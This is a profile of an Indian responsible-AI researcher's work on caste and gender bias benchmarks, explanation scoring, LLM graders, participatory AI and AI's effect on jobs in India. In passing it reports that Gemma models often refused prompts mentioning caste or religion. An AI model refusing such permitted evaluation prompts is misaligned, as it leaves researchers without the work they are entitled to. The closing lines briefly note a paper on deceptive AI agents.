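*IndiCASA* (Santhosh, Govind and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 2,575 English sentences about caste, gender, religion, disability and socioeconomic status. The paper appeared at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, and Krishnan was the third of its five authors. The dataset has 1,390 stereotypes and 1,185 "anti-stereotypes", which reverse them. For example, one stereotype puts a Dalit family in a small, cramped hut, and its anti-stereotype puts them in a luxurious mansion. Language models wrote variations on sentences from an earlier dataset, IndiBias, and language experts and social scientists then corrected or removed them.

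The researchers used the sentences to train an encoder, software that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. An ordinary encoder gives nearly the same numbers to "Brahmin" and "Dalit" versions of a sentence, because only one word differs. So they used contrastive training, which pushes the numbers for two sentences closer together if both are stereotypes or both are anti-stereotypes, and further apart if they are of opposite kinds. They tested the result on sentences held back from training, comparing only those about the same subject. For the encoder they chose, the difference between the average similarity of same-kind pairs and that of opposite-kind pairs rose from 0.016 to 0.445.

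They could then test a language model as follows:

1. They take a sentence from IndiBias and hide the identity, as in "[MASK] family lived in a luxurious mansion".
2. The model fills the gap five times.
3. The encoder compares each completed sentence with a known stereotype and a known anti-stereotype and assigns it to the closer one. The majority decides.
4. If $p$ is the share of sentences that end up as stereotypes, the bias score is $200 \times |p - 0.5|$.

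A model with no preference scores 0. A model that produces stereotypes either 75% or 25% of the time scores 50, because the score measures the size of a preference, not its direction. Llama 3.2, for instance, received a gender score of 10.7 even though it leaned slightly against gender stereotypes.

| Model | Caste | Religion | Disability | Gender | Socioeconomic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
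| Gemma 2 9B | 25.0 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 37.1 | 20.4 | 21.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.3 | 1.6 | 33.3 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7 | 1.2 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.2 | 8.6 | 33.3 | 10.7 | 2.6 | 14.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 24.4 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 22.2 | 24.3 |
| Mistral 8B | 25.0 | 6.3 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 28.3 | 24.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.4 | 7.7 | 27.3 | 3.8 | 16.7 | 14.6 |

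Disability scored worst in five of the seven models and gender in the other two. (The figures in the paper's discussion differ from those in its results table, such as 35.1 instead of 50.0 for Phi-3.5 on disability.) The disability results seem to rest on very few sentences. For six of the models, the share of stereotypes equals a whole number out of 24, from 14 to 18, so only four sentences separate the best of these from the worst. Taken alone, only Phi-3.5's 18 out of 24 would be unlikely from an unbiased model. But all seven models lean towards the stereotype, so the general pattern is more believable than the ranking.

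Religion had the lowest bias score in five models. Santhosh and colleagues suggest that developers around the world have worked harder on religious bias. The encoder may also be worse at recognising this bias, since religious sentences were the hardest for it to separate. Random encoder errors would push the share of stereotypes towards 50%, making a model look less biased than it is. The Gemma models also often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion.

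The IndiCASA paper identifies different weaknesses in earlier Indian datasets. SPICE has over 2,000 sentences from open-ended surveys, but most respondents were urban university students. IndianBHED has 229 examples on caste and religion, and its test makes models choose between two fixed options. IndiBias covers more traits than IndiCASA, including age and region, but the sentences in each of its 800 pairs differ by only one word. IndiCASA offers more varied sentences for each subject, though language models wrote many of them, so they may partly reflect how those models represent Indian stereotypes.

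IndiBias is available in English and Hindi, while IndiCASA is only in English. A model could behave differently in Tamil or Bengali, where the words for caste and gender have other associations. CeRAI lists a separate project on stereotypes in Indian languages but gives no results. The project team is Krishnan, Sameer Deshpande, Chaithanya V, Ravindran and Anindita Sahoo.

### Explanations and automated grading

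A model's explanation can sound convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that covers both how convincing an explanation is and how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning. Krishnan was the third of four authors, and the paper appeared at FAccT 2025, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

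The first half of the score is plausibility, the average of correctness and consistency. Correctness measures how closely the explanation matches an expert's, with extra weight on medical terms and a check that the explanation addresses the question. Consistency measures how stable that match is when the researchers repeat or reword the question.

The second half, faithfulness, has three components. One checks whether the explanation can answer questions based on it. Another reverses the explanation and checks whether the model changes its answer to fit. The last removes key words from the context and checks whether the model admits that it no longer knows. With $P$ for plausibility and $F$ for faithfulness, the final score is

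$$T = \frac{P+F}{2} - \frac{(P-F)^2}{2(P+F)} = \frac{2PF}{P+F}$$

This is again a harmonic mean. The team tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on two medical datasets. QPain contains cases about pain treatment, and PubMedQA contains questions about research papers.

| Model | Type | QPain | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | general | 0.662 | 0.534 |
| Gemma 7B | general | 0.362 | 0.690 |
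| Phi-3.5 | general | 0.307 | 0.390 |
| MMed-Llama3 8B | medical | 0.449 | 0.518 |
| BioMistral 7B | medical | 0.361 | 0.321 |
| Meditron 7B | medical | 0.297 | 0.282 |

The results only partly support the paper's main finding, that general models tend to give more trustworthy explanations than medical ones. Llama 3 beat its medical relative, MMed-Llama3, on both datasets, but Phi-3.5 lost to MMed-Llama3 on both. The researchers also seem to have left the question-answering component out of the faithfulness scores, since 11 of the 12 published figures equal the average of the other two components. If they had included it, Llama 3 would still lead comfortably on QPain, but MMed-Llama3 would move slightly ahead on PubMedQA, by about 0.55 to 0.52.

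The gap between the two halves is clearer, with plausibility ranging from 0.63 to 0.79 and faithfulness from 0.18 to 0.65. Part of this gap comes from the consistency measure, which is far too lenient. In one of the paper's examples, a model starts with a sensible explanation but produces gibberish on the fifth attempt. A model that did this once in every five attempts would still score about 0.95 for consistency. Even so, faithfulness is low, and it matters more than plausibility to a doctor deciding whether to rely on an explanation. *KANEx* (Shailya, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) later used LExT's correctness measure to score written explanations of chest X-rays. Krishnan is the fifth of seven authors on this paper for the medical imaging conference MICCAI 2026.

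Many evaluations now use one language model to grade another against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the language-processing conference EMNLP 2026 with Krishnan as third of four authors, tested this practice. The team trained a classifier to predict a grader's verdicts from the rubric alone, without the answer, and it did better than chance. That could mean only that some criteria are harder to meet, so they also ran a more direct test. They gave the grader, Qwen2.5-7B, pairs of answers to health questions, one written to meet a criterion and one to violate it. Its verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they reversed the criterion instead, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by LLaMA. Another small model wrote the reversed texts, and some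 may have been faulty despite a manual check, but this is unlikely to explain such low figures. The choice of grader matters more, because *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues) compared thirteen graders and found that only the best and largest agreed reasonably well with people. A 7-billion-parameter model was therefore always likely to do badly. Sensitivity to the rubric may still be a wider problem, since *When Rubrics Backfire* tested several models and found that seemingly harmless edits to a rubric lowered graders' accuracy by up to 27.9%.

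## Policy work and public statements

### Essays and press features

CeRAI lists only two pieces for the public that Krishnan wrote alone, both essays for its Substack newsletter in 2024. The first, "Nuances of Fairness in AI Models", was published on 31 May. It covers competing definitions of fairness, the trade-offs between them and how a fair outcome depends on context, according to the summary in WSAI's *Nuances of Fairness in AI Models* (2024).

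In a hypothetical example of this trade-off, a hospital has 60 places in a follow-up clinic and offers them to patients whose predicted risk is above 20%. Of 100 urban and 100 rural patients, 40 urban and 20 rural patients are above that threshold. The rule satisfies individual fairness because patients with the same predicted risk are treated the same, but it fails group fairness because urban patients get a place twice as often. If the hospital instead gave each group 30 places, it would violate individual fairness by turning away ten urban patients above the threshold and admitting ten rural patients below it.

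The better rule depends on why the rates differ. If rural patients really are healthier, the first rule makes sense. If their records are thinner and the model underestimates their risk, equal places may partly correct the error. The model's scores alone cannot show which explanation is correct, so someone has to find out how the hospital collected its data.

The second essay, WSAI's *Evaluating Deployability of LLMs* (2024), appeared on 3 July 2024. It offers a framework for judging whether a large language model is ready for real use, with criteria that go beyond benchmark scores to include safety and responsible deployment. CeRAI's *Roundup* (2024), a newsletter from that spring, had already described InSaAF, the test of language models on Indian law, as a pilot experiment in measuring deployability. The centre planned to look at other fields in India as well.

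InSaAF covers only accuracy and fairness, so it is not a full test of readiness. A court would also want to know how lawyers use the answers and who is responsible when an answer is wrong.

Three publications featured Krishnan in 2025. The Hindu reported in its headline that IIT Madras researchers "warn against unchecked use of AI in law", and it mentioned their Legal Safety Score. Hindustan Times ran a feature on how the institute's scientists evaluate bias "through an Indian lens", which probably drew on the IndiCASA dataset of stereotypes. The magazine Happiest Health included him in "A Prescription for Fairness", a story on AI in health.

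The publications wrote these headlines, and The Hindu's headline attributes the warning to the researchers as a group, so they are weak evidence of Krishnan's own opinions. The warning is reasonable even though the models in InSaAF were out of date by 2025, because the case for checking a legal tool before using it does not depend on how those models scored.

### Public participation in AI

Krishnan has done nearly all of his policy work with others. In 2024 he co-wrote two papers on participatory AI, the idea that people affected by an AI system should have a say in how it is built and used. CeRAI produced them with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an independent think tank that advises Indian governments on legislation. Krishnan was fifth of six authors on the first paper, which sets out principles, and third of five on the second, which applies them to actual uses of AI. In the first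 paper, Jauhar and colleagues also thank him for taking part in a consultation on an earlier draft, so he may have begun as an outside reader.

They argue that participation is fair, because people whose lives a system may change should be able to raise concerns about it, and practical, because those people know things that developers do not. Telangana, for example, uses facial recognition to authenticate pensioners. Pensioners might be able to tell the developers early on that many of them share a phone or have trouble holding a camera steady, which a test on office staff would not reveal.

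The authors divide the life of an AI system into design, development and deployment, followed by continuous monitoring, though they acknowledge that these phases blend into one another. Their method is to identify the people with a stake in the system, decide who should take part in each phase, and set rules for combining their responses and acting on them.

They also point to areas where participation is already established, mostly in Indian law:

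| Precedent | Who takes part | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources | Indigenous peoples and local communities with traditional knowledge | Give or refuse consent in advance; share in the benefits |
| Land Acquisition Act, 2013 | Affected families and village assemblies | Contribute to a study of the social impact; give or refuse consent to some acquisitions |
| Forest Rights Act, 2006 | Village assemblies and forest communities | Take part in the recognition of forest rights; appeal at two levels |
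| Indian labour law | Workers and trade unions | Bargain collectively; appeal if the authorities refuse to register a union |
| Town planning in Japan | Residents | Raise concerns and propose ideas at meetings, in workshops or online |

The precedents give people very different amounts of power. Under the land law, some acquisitions for private companies need the consent of 80% of affected families, so the families can stop a project. Residents at a Japanese planning workshop can offer advice, but the authorities don't have to take it. A company could follow either model and call its AI system "participatory". Jauhar and colleagues describe the aim as giving more groups "decision-making authority", which is closer to the land law.

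That would be hard with facial recognition, one of their main examples. Police in Delhi, Punjab, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh use it, and they note that misidentification by such systems has led to arrests and even imprisonment. A land acquisition affects a known set of families, so officials can work out how many make up 80%, but a police camera affects everyone who walks past it. Someone has to choose who will speak for these people, and if the police or the supplier chooses, the consultation could easily become a formality.

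The timing of public consultation also matters. According to the paper, a project usually begins with four questions: whether AI is necessary, whether earlier work supports the approach, whether good data exists and whether the plan is feasible. Many people who object to police facial recognition dispute that it is necessary. If consultation starts only after the police have decided that it is, the public can help make the system more accurate but has little chance of preventing it.

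Another common objection to consultation is its cost, since meetings and surveys take time and a small developer may struggle to pay for them. But much of the harm from mistakes falls on the person wrongly arrested rather than on the developer. Developers therefore have less reason to consult than the public has to want consultation, and too few will probably do it voluntarily. A government could address this by making consultation a condition of purchase, which would be particularly easy for police technology because the state is the customer.

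### AI and jobs in India

Krishnan is the last-listed author on *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, a 2026 CeRAI discussion paper he wrote with Ravindran, V. S. Srividhya and K. S. Venkataraghavan. The paper is almost certainly the white paper covered in *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs calls for India-specific labour*, a report by the news agency IANS on 26 October 2026, although the report doesn't give the paper's title or authors.

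The researchers object to asking whether AI will take a given job. They separate four levels: the task, the job, the occupation and the outcome in the labour market. AI usually automates some of the tasks in a job, and how many depends on the kind of work, the sector, regulation and, especially in India, the cost of access to AI. They sort jobs into two broad groups: those in which AI does most of the skilled work and the person mainly checks the results, and those in which the person still leads and uses AI as a tool.

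Their evidence comes from outsourced business services, manufacturing, small businesses, sanitation, financial services, law and software engineering. They found that no job in the sample had disappeared outright, but every one had changed, through help with particular tasks, a new division of tasks or a new role operating the machine.

This is only partly reassuring, because a study of how jobs change cannot show how many people will hold them. Suppose ten people process insurance claims, and AI begins drafting the decisions. If five people can check all the drafts, the job still exists in a new form, but half the staff are no longer needed. The sample also gives little indication of how common each kind of change is across India, and the researchers treat their categories as hypotheses for later studies to test.

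The more useful part of the paper is its account of why employers automate, because the researchers match each reason to a different response.

| Reason for using AI | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| To cut costs | Support workers who have to move, and watch for excessive automation |
| To do something only the most advanced AI can do | Invest in making such AI affordable |
| To meet regulatory requirements | Set clear liability rules before deployment |
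| To remove people from dangerous work | Provide funding that does not depend on cost savings |
| To repair service quality after automation failed | Be cautious about how far automation can go |

The fourth row is particularly relevant to India. Where wages are low, a machine that replaces a sanitation worker in a dangerous job may never pay for itself, so an employer who considers only cost will keep sending people to do the job.

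The researchers recommend that India continue to encourage the spread of AI, fund research on its own labour market, and combine adoption with organised help for workers changing jobs. If adoption outpaces the research, the government will be designing this help without knowing which workers need it.

They also ask where future experts will come from. People have traditionally learned a field by doing its entry-level work, much of which AI may take over. This is a serious problem for jobs that mainly involve checking AI output. A reviewer who has never drafted a contract will find it harder to notice a bad clause, so human review that works with today's experienced staff may fail once they retire.

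The researchers expect the situation to change as AI takes on whole workflows instead of single tasks. They plan interviews and other field research with employers and workers, and may extend the work to education and health care.

### Training for officials and other projects

According to WSAI's *Responsible AI*, IIT Madras has launched a national programme to train government officials in AI because governments now use it in work ranging from welfare delivery to regulatory oversight. This is probably the "Capacity Building Program for Government Officials" that CeRAI lists among Krishnan's projects. CeRAI names Krishnan, Ravindran, Geetha Raju and Devika Jay, along with the centre's other project leads, but does not say which of them designs or teaches the course.

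So far, little is public about his other policy projects beyond their titles and teams. "From Principles to Practice" is about responsible AI in Indian health care, a subject close to Krishnan's technical work. The project's seven members include Urvashi Aneja, a policy analyst who also took part in the consultation on the participatory AI paper.

UPRIGHT examines how people come to use generative AI in risky ways, and compares richer and poorer parts of the world. Its full title refers to "socio-technical pathways", which suggests the team is studying users' circumstances as well as the software. CeRAI calls it a "seeding project", so it is presumably at an early stage. Krishnan works on it with Ravindran, Raju, Oscar Oviedo-Trespalacios and Krishnan Narayanan.

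CeRAI also lists him on a global dialogue on AI governance and on Saakshya, a system for detecting and governing deepfakes that involves IIT Jodhpur. Another project, with Sivaramakrishnan Guruvayur and Srinath K. R., uses case studies to put responsible AI principles into practice. The researchers behind the white paper on jobs plan to connect their next studies to this project.

Krishnan has publicly addressed fairness, readiness for use, law, health care, participation and employment. CeRAI's list of his papers, essays, press features and projects includes no statement on catastrophic risk or on AI more advanced than today's. In his work on the Legal Safety Score, "safety" means a combination of accuracy and equal treatment. Others at the centre have studied a different kind of safety. In spring 2024, CeRAI reported that its researcher Atharvan D and colleagues at Princeton, Stanford and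 elsewhere had submitted a paper on deception by autonomous AI agents. Krishnan's list does not include that paper.
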